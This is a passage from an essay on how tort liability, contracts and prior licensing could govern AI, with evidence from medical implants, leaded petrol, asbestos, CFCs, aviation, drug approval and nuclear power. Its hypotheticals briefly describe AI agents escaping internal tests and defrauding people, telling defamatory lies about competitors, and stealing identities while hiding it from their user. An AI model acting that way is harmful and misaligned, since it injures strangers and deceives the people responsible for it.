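Liability could discourage innovation by making risky products more expensive to sell, or encourage it by giving companies a reason to invent safer ones. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared what large American manufacturers spent on liability in the early 1980s with what they spent on research. Firms with higher liability costs did more product research when those costs were low or moderate, but the relationship became negative when costs were very high. At the average cost in the sample, liability was associated with a 15% increase in research and development intensity. Because the study compared different firms in a single period, part of this association may exist because inventive firms attract more lawsuits.

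In 2017, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo reported that when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, patenting of medical devices fell significantly on average. They reasoned that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that makes injuries less likely, which gives companies more reason to invent it.

Their next study found the opposite effect in medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and, unlike Vitek, could pay damages. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. DuPont had warned device makers that it was not responsible for testing whether its materials were safe in the body, but this did not prevent the lawsuits. In a letter of January 1993, which Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont told implant makers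 that it was changing its supply policy because of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with them.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose reputation had suffered directly. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patenting in the two groups had not been diverging before then. Implant patenting by American firms also fell significantly relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere. Implant approvals by the Food and Drug Administration fell too. But DuPont and the other suppliers did not reduce their polymer research, because implants were a small part of their business.

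In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo describe this part of their analysis as only illustrative. They estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the injuries some of those devices might have caused, so the net cost could be smaller.

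Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI. A frontier developer sells one model to thousands of businesses, many of them small enough to go bankrupt after one large claim. If a hospital start-up's product injures someone, the patient's lawyers will look for whoever has money, and the developer may decide that medicine isn't worth the risk. But DuPont's customers decided what to do with its material, whereas an AI developer trains its model to behave in certain ways and can often change that behaviour after the sale. The 1998 exemption excluded anyone who helped to design the implant, so a similar exemption for AI might give little protection to a developer that had adapted its model for medical use.

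Liability may also affect how careful users are. In 1994 Congress barred most product liability suits over small aircraft more than eighteen years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that aircraft had fewer accidents once they became exempt, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. This comparison can't show whether the law changed how manufacturers design new aircraft, because the exempt aircraft had been built long before. The finding is most relevant to AI where the customer controls the risk, for instance by deciding whether an agent may spend money without approval.

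Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a more recent study of leading device companies, found that companies facing lawsuits and others selling the same kind of device became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not slow their patenting. Together with the earlier work, this suggests that liability can discourage particular products, sometimes severely, but doesn't generally reduce invention.

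### Advocates who want less liability

Defenders of free experimentation disagree about how much liability they want. Dickinson would apply the general law without special immunities. Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, observes that many of America's most successful technologies faced rather little liability. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he mentions liability waivers for COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone masts and social media.

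Two of these examples fit poorly with permissionless experimentation. American regulators had to authorise the vaccines before doctors could give them to the public, and a company needs a federal licence to launch a rocket. In both cases the public gave up some of its right to sue, but officials checked the technology first. The companies had less liability because they had prior permission, which is nearly the reverse of what advocates recommend for AI.

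Software is a better example because it developed with neither licences nor much liability. Ball calls this lack of liability software's "liability wall". Tort law deals mainly with physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care for a programmer. Companies also sell programs "as is", under non-negotiable terms that disclaim all liability. Makers of physical products used similar disclaimers until American judges refused to enforce them in the mid-twentieth century.

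Ball credits software with driving American growth for at least two decades and fears that tort liability would end this. He may be right, but software had other advantages. It costs almost nothing to copy, and for most of its history a bug was more likely to destroy someone's work than to injure anyone. The growth occurred while software was free from liability, but no one has measured how much of it would have happened otherwise.

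Section 230, which the Communications of the ACM advocates want to extend, covers users' posts and not software in general, as Ball points out. No other statute protects software as a whole, so in principle ordinary tort law already applies. Ball notes that Apple has paid hundreds of millions of dollars over the software that manages iPhone batteries. In another case, plaintiffs blamed fatal car crashes on a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and Section 230 did not shield Snap, the company behind the app. An AI developer would have even more trouble claiming immunity because its own model produces the words, though lawmakers and lawyers are still arguing about whether Section 230 applies.

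The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives Section 230 much of the credit for the success of the American internet. Its paper *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* cites an advertising industry group's estimate that the digital economy is worth $4.9 trillion, or 18% of American output. That figure covers the whole sector, not just the part that would have disappeared if platforms had been liable for their users' posts.

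### Who should pay for a customer's misuse?

Ball's case for a narrower protection is stronger. In another essay in Hyperdimensional, he argues that the United States sharply limited the tort liability of railways, telephone networks, electricity companies and internet providers for what their customers did. These companies are still liable for their own mistakes. A power company may have to compensate people whose property its badly maintained lines damage, but it is not liable when a burglar uses its electricity to light a room. He would treat AI developers the same way. He thinks a company should be liable if its model escaped during internal tests and began defrauding people.

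Ball imagines a struggling business that buys an AI sales agent from a start-up, which built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The managers tell the agent to be more aggressive, and in a few of its many thousands of conversations it tells defamatory lies about competitors. Everyone agrees that the competitors have a claim, but it is unclear against whom. Ball expects them to sue the frontier developer because it has the most money. The rise of litigation finance, in which investors pay for a lawsuit in return for part of the damages, would help them keep the case going for years.

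Calabresi would assign liability to the least-cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Here that seems to be the managers, who could have written a better instruction. But if the same model defamed people in response to many harmless instructions, it would be cheaper for the developer to correct the model once than for thousands of customers to guard against the problem. A rule that always held the developer liable, or always the customer, would therefore sometimes make the wrong party pay. Employers already pay for many of their employees' torts, partly because, as Shavell explains, the employer often understands the danger better and can reduce it.

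Ball also worries about how juries would treat a developer's own safety work. He pictures a lawyer asking the company whether it knew that agents could misbehave and had published a plan to deal with the risk. A truthful company would say yes, which would help prove that the harm was foreseeable. Under negligence, a developer might therefore face less legal risk if it studied its models less. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays whether or not it knew of the danger, but Ball likes that rule least.

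In his essay on liability, Ball suggests using contracts instead. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate how to divide the risks of each use. A florist might get generous protection from the developer, and a hospital much less. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims, though lawmakers could set minimum terms and require the developer to publish basic information about its models. Ball has also proposed private certification bodies. He accepts that contracts would probably not be enough for catastrophic risks, which he thinks managers tend to ignore even when they face liability.

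Shavell's early work helps show when contracts would be enough. If diners know how likely each restaurant is to poison them, the liability rule makes no difference, because they avoid the dirty ones or insist on lower prices. If they know only the average risk, a clean restaurant cannot charge more than a dirty one, so without liability it has no financial reason to stay clean. Customers of an AI company would therefore need reliable information about that company's model, which Ball recognises when he asks for published tests.

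But even perfect information would protect only the customers. One reader commented on Ball's essay that the hard question was what a negligent developer owes an injured stranger who never signed a contract. Ball would allow the contracts to include compensation for bystanders, but the two companies negotiating would have little reason to offer much. His system would need a law guaranteeing strangers compensation before it took away their right to sue.

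### The expense of going to court

The R Street Institute is more concerned with the cost of litigation. Its essay says American tort costs grew by 7% a year between 2016 and 2022, nearly twice as fast as the economy, and that lawyers and administration absorb 70 to 80 cents of every dollar. It also argues that a claim about AI may involve the laboratory that built the model, a firm that adapted it and a platform that sold it, so companies can't tell in advance what they might owe. Small companies often can't bear that financial risk, though large ones can. The essay lists asbestos, small aircraft, tobacco and pesticides as fields where reliance on litigation failed.

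If R Street's figure is right, the courts are a very expensive way to compensate injured people, but they could still make companies careful. A company that loses $10 million in court has the same reason to avoid a second case whether its victims keep $8 million or $2 million. High legal costs can increase the pressure on a defendant, though they also discourage people with small claims from suing. R Street complains both that AI companies would face a huge number of claims and that arbitration clauses and other obstacles would keep many genuine victims out of court. The two complaints are compatible, but the second is an argument for making courts easier to use. R Street accepts that some liability will be necessary, for instance when a defective system causes tangible injuries.

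The institute also warns against holding driverless cars to a stricter standard than human drivers. If the company behind a driverless taxi paid for every crash, while human drivers paid only when they were careless, the safer technology might cost more to run. This is a good reason to treat the two alike, but that could also be done by making human drivers strictly liable, which Shavell's criticism of the rule about common activities does not rule out.

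Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that many of his colleagues have overlooked the cost of insurance in favouring strict liability for companies that sell AI commercially. They favour it because victims will struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. Geistfeld's objection is that many victims already have health insurance. When a company's liability insurance covers the same injury, the public pays for both policies, through its own premiums and through higher prices.

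Suppose strict liability prevents $20 worth of injuries per customer each year but adds $30 to the price of the product for duplicate insurance. Customers are then safer but $10 worse off overall. Geistfeld argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if the numbers turn out this way, but does not claim that they always will. The argument is strongest when the victims are customers, because a stranger injured by someone else's AI agent may never have bought the product and so may not have paid the higher price. Less of the insurance is duplicated where a health insurer can recover its costs from the company that caused the injury.

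### Can liability work when experts disagree?

In 2025 Congress considered a bill that included a ten-year ban on many state AI laws. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas supported the ban. According to Weil, Frazier argued that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and be hardest on small developers. He also argued that judges and state governments lacked the technical expertise to apply the rules consistently. Frazier thought it was too early to rely on existing tort law because people had not yet settled what to expect of AI. The Senate removed the ban from the bill that summer.

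Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A legislature has to decide how dangerous AI is before it can write sensible safety rules, and experts disagree about this more than about almost anything else. Liability does not require them to agree, because the more harm AI turns out to cause, the more developers will pay. Weil also argues that strict liability would not create a confusing patchwork of state laws, because a company would have the same reason to avoid harm in every state and would not have to follow different procedures in each.

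Weil's system is a strong answer to anyone who wants to wait for consensus before making companies responsible, but it relies on the developer's own estimate of p(x), the chance of an accident. A company that believes its model is safe expects to pay nothing, so it spends nothing extra on care, and competition may favour the companies most confident that their models are safe. Liability corrects their mistake only after the harm, which is soon enough for a faulty sales agent but possibly not for a larger error. An insurer with its own money at stake could provide a second estimate earlier, if it had enough evidence to make one.

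Weil helped to design Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which addresses a narrower problem. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides what it is doing, so the user could not reasonably have known. To win against the developer under current law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Under the bill, they could recover from the developer by proving that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. For torts that require intent, a court would presume the intent it would infer if a person had behaved similarly, and the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

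### Is freedom without liability a subsidy?

Weil compares AI developers with polluters. Steel is useful, but a steel company should still pay for the damage its smoke does, or it will produce too much steel and use methods that are too dirty. In the battery example, a firm with complete immunity would not hire even the watchman. Each test would then impose $20,000 of expected harm on the neighbour, who would bear part of the cost of the firm's research without having agreed to.

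The strongest argument that liability deters useful innovation is that inventors also create benefits for which nobody pays them. A new battery may lead other firms to better ones, and the original firm will receive little of the money they make. If it has to pay for all the harm its work causes but receives only part of the benefit, it may innovate too little. Ball makes a related point about juries, who can see the injured person but not the many people whom a technology has helped slightly. Weil answers that developers who expect AI to be enormously profitable will still invest in it even if they have to pay for the harm it causes. That seems likely for frontier developers, but less obviously true of a small company with a useful product and thin margins.

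Even if innovation deserves public support, immunity is a poor way to provide it. Immunity saves a company the compensation it would otherwise owe, so a firm whose product injures many people receives more support than a firm whose equally useful product injures nobody. The losses also fall on whoever happens to be injured. A research grant or tax credit would support both firms, and taxpayers would pay for it.

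The objection does not apply to every limit on liability. A rule that an electricity company need not pay for a burglar's crimes does not subsidize the company, because the burglar is the one who should pay. A waiver that comes with a public compensation fund is a subsidy, but the victims do not have to finance it. The objection is strongest when the limit protects a developer that could have prevented the harm cheaply but did not, and a stranger has to bear the loss.

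## What does the history of earlier technologies show?

People corrected problems with some earlier technologies within months of the first sign of trouble, and with others only after two generations. The table compares six cases by the date of the first warning, the date of the first action that substantially reduced the harm, what prompted that action, and what happened in between. The last case is a licensing system that went wrong, included because delays can also kill people.

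| Case | First warning | First effective correction | Main cause of the correction | Toll in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1973–76 | Regulation | Tens of millions of children exposed to harmful levels of lead |
| Asbestos, Britain and United States | 1898 | 1970s | Lawsuits and workplace rules | Hundreds of thousands of deaths, many of them still to come in the 1970s |
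| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 | Treaty | Damage to the ozone layer that will last until about the 2060s |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | 1959 | 1961 | A doctor's warning and a newspaper report | About 10,000 injured children worldwide |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2018 | 2019 | Regulators grounded it | 157 deaths in a second crash |
| Slow drug approval, United States | 1973 | 1992 | New legislation | Unknown |

### Leaded petrol

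In the early 1920s General Motors wanted a fuel additive that would stop its new engines from knocking. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. Alcohol also worked, and Midgley had promoted it in October 1921 by driving a car on a 30% alcohol blend to a meeting of engineers. But lead promised much larger profits.

In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee date the first warning about leaded petrol to 1922, when a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive died within about a week, several after hallucinating, and 35 others showed severe symptoms. New York State banned leaded petrol.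 The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

The committee studied 252 people for seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might give different results and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and manufacturers paid for all the research for the next forty years. Their leading expert, Robert Kehoe, found lead even in Mexican farmers who lived far from any industry, and concluded that it was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. He lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

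Critics of permissionless experimentation often cite leaded petrol, which officials examined and cleared before most drivers had used it. A licensing board with the same evidence in 1926 would probably have granted a licence. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the ground that it was entirely safe, and so blocked the feedback on which a market depends.

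The move away from leaded petrol began almost by accident. The Clean Air Act of 1970 pushed car makers to fit catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead, so General Motors turned against the leaded petrol it had invented. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered a gradual reduction in the lead added to petrol, on health grounds. The additive makers sued and won, then lost on appeal in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Herbert Needleman was a party to the dispute over lead's harm, since his 1979 study linked lead in children's milk teeth to lower intelligence scores, but later research has supported him.

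According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000. The Oxford Lead Symposium notes that Japan regulated it before either the United States or Europe. The Nation estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures from leaded petrol between 1927 and 1987.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is the best historical test of ex post liability, because lawsuits eventually reached the companies responsible. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but only for certain processes in asbestos factories, and most builders and shipyard workers who later handled the material had no such protection. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely associated with asbestos, usually appears twenty to fifty years after exposure. The edie news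 report *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* put the deaths from it in the hundreds of thousands.

American workers generally could not sue their employers, because workers' compensation schemes replaced that right with fixed payments, so they had to sue the asbestos manufacturers instead. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had died before it was delivered, and held the manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn him. Lawyers in later cases obtained company letters from the 1930s that no inspector had found in forty years. In one, an executive wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are."

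Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 with about 16,500 lawsuits pending. The trust that took over its liabilities soon ran short of money, and since the mid-1990s it has paid claimants a tenth or less of the value of their claims. Stephen Carroll and colleagues at RAND reported in 2005 that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion, of which claimants received 42%, and at least 73 companies had gone bankrupt.

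Asbestos liability failed as compensation, as the R Street Institute rightly says, but did better as a deterrent. American consumption of asbestos peaked in 1973, the year of the *Borel* decision, and had fallen by more than 90% when the EPA tried to ban most uses in 1989. A court threw out most of that ban two years later, but consumption kept falling. Federal limits on workplace dust, introduced in the early 1970s, must also have contributed, and nobody has convincingly separated their effect from that of liability. The decline came about 75 years after the warning and did nothing for people who had already breathed the fibres.

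### CFCs

Midgley also developed the family of gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. They were meant to replace the ammonia and sulphur dioxide in refrigerators, which sometimes leaked and poisoned people in their homes. CFCs did not catch fire or poison people, and by every test a buyer or a court would have applied at the time, they were a great improvement.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a treaty that first limited CFCs and later eliminated them. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted the early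 science but announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

The ozone treaty came thirteen years after the warning, which was fast compared with the response to lead and asbestos, and lawsuits played almost no part. The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close around 2066. NASA scientists later simulated a world that had kept using CFCs and found that it would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

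### Commercial aviation

Flying is the outstanding success. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a colleague calculated the risk of death for each passenger boarding, and MIT News reported their results:

| Period | One death for every |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
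| 2008–17 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million boardings |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39. Barnett, quoted in MIT News, compared this to Moore's law, the steady doubling in the power of computer chips. Deaths vary a lot from year to year because one crash can kill hundreds. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, up from 244 the year before, although the overall accident rate improved.

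Hardly any of aviation is permissionless, even though airlines have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes and international law makes them pay for passengers' deaths and injuries, up to a limit, without proof of negligence. The United States has licensed pilots and certified aircraft since 1926. The industry asked for this regulation because it could not persuade the public to fly without it. An international rule of 1951 commits governments to investigating accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. American law keeps the official accident report out of suits for damages so that witnesses can speak more freely. The industry therefore learns mainly from investigations that were deliberately separated from liability.

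Nobody has measured how much of the safety record is due to each part, but there are some clues. In 1978 Congress let American airlines choose their own fares and routes while keeping the safety rules, and flying continued to get safer. Evidently this economic freedom did no great harm while certification stayed in place. AFP (2024) reported that the risk of dying is far greater in the third and largest of Barnett's three groups of countries. Airlines there fly many of the same aircraft, and their passengers want to avoid crashes just as much, so the gap probably comes from airports, maintenance, training and official supervision, all of which also depend on wealth.

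The history of one cockpit alarm suggests that free experimentation can produce a safety device and regulation can then extend it to airlines that have not bought it. Around 1970 Don Bateman, an engineer at a private company, developed an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. A few airlines had begun to fit it when an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required it on large aircraft.

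Certification can also fail. The FAA had left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing, and pilots did not know about software that could push the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The first crash killed 189 people in October 2018. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after a second crash killed 157 in March 2019. Nielsen thinks Boeing's losses of billions of dollars show the system working well. The losses gave Boeing a reason to be more careful, but in this case the warning was a crash, and the five months before the second crash were not enough time to act on it. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes that IATA worries governments are now completing investigations too slowly.

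### Approval for medicines

Thalidomide is an obvious success for requiring permission before a drug is sold. A West German company sold it from 1957 as a sedative safe enough to take without a prescription, and many women took it for morning sickness. By 1959 doctors had reported nerve damage in patients. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company he suspected that the drug caused severe malformations. The company withdrew it within a day or so of a newspaper publishing his suspicions. The response was fast once somebody had seen the connection, but by then the drug had injured about 10,000 children, many of whom died soon after birth.

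In 1938, after an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, the US Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received the application for thalidomide in September 1960 and kept asking for better data, partly because of reports of nerve damage. The drug never went on sale in the United States, but the applicant had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and the FDA knows of 17 affected American births.

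Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. This was an odd response, because the old law had already kept thalidomide off the US market, and the drug was unsafe but effective as a sedative.

The economist Sam Peltzman examined the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). About 40 new drugs a year reached the American market before the change, and about 16 a year after it. He used the earlier years to predict how many would have appeared under the old law, and attributed most of the fall to the new one. He also found that the new law did very little to reduce the money wasted on useless drugs. He concluded that, on balance, the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on everything they spent on medicines.

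Peltzman probably underestimated the benefit. The FDA used the same law to review drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Another possible explanation for the fall in new drugs was that chemists had already made the easy discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules less. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something besides American law clearly contributed to the fall, but the law seems to have made it considerably worse.

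A 1992 reform provides a better measure of the harm done by delay. Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, so faster review also did some harm. Philipson's figures are good evidence that the FDA had been too slow, but much weaker evidence for abolishing approval, because the faster reviewers still turned drugs down.

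### Licences for nuclear power

Since 1954, American utilities have needed a federal licence to build a nuclear reactor. Critics argue that regulation priced a safe technology out of the market, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and that people died from coal smoke as a result. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. If the critics are right, the reactors that were never built might have prevented many more.

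Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reply that the decline had started earlier and for other reasons. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. They ordered only 11 between 1975 and 1978. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected, and utilities cut back on coal plants too.

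This answers those who blame Three Mile Island alone better than it answers the general charge. One reason reactors cost so much was that safety requirements kept changing during construction, which forced redesigns, caused delays and added interest on the loans. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus reported in 2016 that construction costs had risen steeply in the United States and far less in France, and had fallen in South Korea. All three countries license reactors. Critics objected that the Korean figures had not been independently audited. If the comparison is roughly right, the steep rise in American costs came from how officials and builders ran the system, not from licensing itself.

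### The "Late Lessons" and the count of false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published the best-known collection of cases against waiting for proof in two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). The 2001 volume had 14 case studies, including asbestos and CFCs, and the 2013 volume added leaded petrol and others. In most of them, somebody gave a credible warning and the authorities did nothing for decades. The agency's recommendations, the *Twelve late lessons*, include long-term monitoring, research into early warnings and a comparison of alternatives, none of which requires a ban.

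An obvious criticism is that the editors chose cases by their outcome, so every early warning in the collection turned out to be correct. The Agency says the project's purpose is to illustrate how damaging it can be to neglect or misuse precaution, and choosing cases this way is reasonable for that purpose. But a regulator needs to know what share of all the warnings it receives are correct, which a collection of disasters cannot show, however large it is. For the 2001 volume, the Agency looked for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary and found none it considered strong enough.

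Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap in the second volume. They collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation, and accepted only four:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than expected.
- In 1976 the government began to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It stopped after 40 million people, when doctors reported a rare nerve disease in some of those vaccinated.
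- From 1977 the sweetener saccharin had to carry a cancer warning, because it caused tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people.
- After 1968 the FDA stopped approving the irradiation of food to kill germs, and began again only in the early 1980s.

About a third of the other cases involved real risks, such as acid rain. For another third, the paper says "the jury is still out". It concludes that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

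The figures do not support so much confidence. A case counted as a false alarm only if the government had regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", or 67%, that the danger was not real. According to a hostile commentary published by Cambridge Network, this confidence was the authors' own subjective judgement. The rule also counts unresolved cases in favour of precaution, although some are resolved later. Mobile phones were one such case, and in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded that they probably do not cause brain cancer. Nuclear power does not count as a false alarm either, partly because the American halt was never a formal ban. That reasoning overlooks that licensing usually stops a technology without a formal ban.

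Four out of 88 is not the error rate of precaution, because the 88 are only the complaints that somebody published. Nobody would have complained about a medicine or machine that was never developed because of a rule. Two of the four accepted cases, the corn and the vaccine, were government programmes that did not restrict any technology. Hansen and Tickner do show, more narrowly, that many popular horror stories about overregulation are wrong or unproven.

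### The internet

Advocates of permissionless experimentation regard the internet as their best case. Governments paid for its early development, but nobody needed a licence to start a website, a search engine or an online shop. In 1997 the Clinton administration made this official policy, saying that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. The internet has since brought very large benefits, including some that a licensing board would probably have blocked, such as an encyclopaedia that anyone could edit.

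The internet is much weaker evidence for liability after harm. The history of software and Section 230 suggests that American companies had the freedom to experiment without most of the liability. This left undecided whether social media harms young people, which researchers still dispute. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Both results could be true, since a small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority.

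More than 40 American states sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in October 2023 over harm to young users, nearly twenty years after the site opened. Australia went further in December 2025 and barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the major platforms. If the critics are right about the harm, correcting it has taken about as long as correcting slow drug approval did. If they are wrong, Australia's ban may prove to be a false alarm like those on Hansen and Tickner's list.

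### What separates the good cases from the bad

The delay between cause and harm seems to matter most. A badly designed airliner crashes while its designers are still at work and its manufacturer still has money. Asbestos killed people decades after they breathed it in, by which time the managers responsible had retired and the companies owed more than they could pay.

How easily a harm can be traced to its cause matters nearly as much. Lenz could connect thalidomide to the injuries because they were so unusual. Had the drug slightly increased the rate of a common heart defect, doctors might have kept prescribing it for years. Mesothelioma has few causes other than asbestos, which helped victims in court, whereas a doctor can't tell from a child's poor performance at school that lead is responsible.

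Liability also works better when the harm is concentrated. The family of someone who dies in a plane crash has a strong reason to hire a lawyer, and so did an insulation worker dying from asbestos exposure. Leaded petrol lowered the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, and most of their parents never knew. How much a correction achieves then depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Regulators can ground a fleet of aircraft within hours, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and lead from old exhausts is still in the soil.

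Governments agreed to limit CFCs within thirteen years of the first warning that they could damage the ozone layer, even though nearly every factor in this account made them hard to control. Governments could do so because independent scientists could measure the damage and only a few companies made the gases, the largest of which could expect to sell the substitutes. By contrast, the lead and asbestos industries controlled much of the evidence about their products for decades.

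The same features explain why mistakes under prior permission take a long time to correct, because, as Thierer stresses, the harm from delay is almost invisible. Nineteen years passed between Peltzman's study and the law that sped up the FDA, and even then the pressure came largely from drug companies and people with AIDS, who knew exactly which medicines they were waiting for.

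## What if the harm is greater than anyone can pay?

A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that amount doesn't make it more careful. Shavell analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $20 million precaution would reduce the chance to 0.2%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $80 million, from $100 million to $20 million. But if the developer has $1 billion in assets, it can lose at most $1 billion, whatever the court awards. The precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $8 million, from $10 million to $2 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

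| Firm's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| $2.5 billion | $25 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion or more | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |

In the notation of the basic liability model, the firm minimises x + p(x)·min(h, y), where y is the value of what it owns. Under strict liability, the precaution pays for itself only if the firm has at least $2.5 billion. Under negligence, $2 billion is enough, because a firm that takes the care the court requires owes nothing.

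There is some evidence that firms behave this way. The economist Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that after Texas required oil and gas producers to carry a form of insurance against environmental damage, small firms produced less and did less damage. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses a benchmark of $20 billion, which Trout thinks is the most liability cover any company can buy. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the subject. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay $20 billion and that many start-ups could not, but he was unsure about OpenAI, then worth $300 billion. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking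 investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It could now probably raise $20 billion, unless the accident frightened its investors.

Much larger harms are possible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. No company could pay for that. Victims may also be unable to collect from a rich company if it keeps its assets abroad. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) suggests that countries agree by treaty to enforce each other's court judgments.

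### When nobody is left to sue

American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, Weil estimates that liability insurance policies max out at around $10 billion, enough to pay for 1,000 deaths at that value. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, which is uninsurable, and most of the victims' families would receive almost nothing. A worse disaster might stop the courts from working, and if humans went extinct, no one would be left to sue or be sued.

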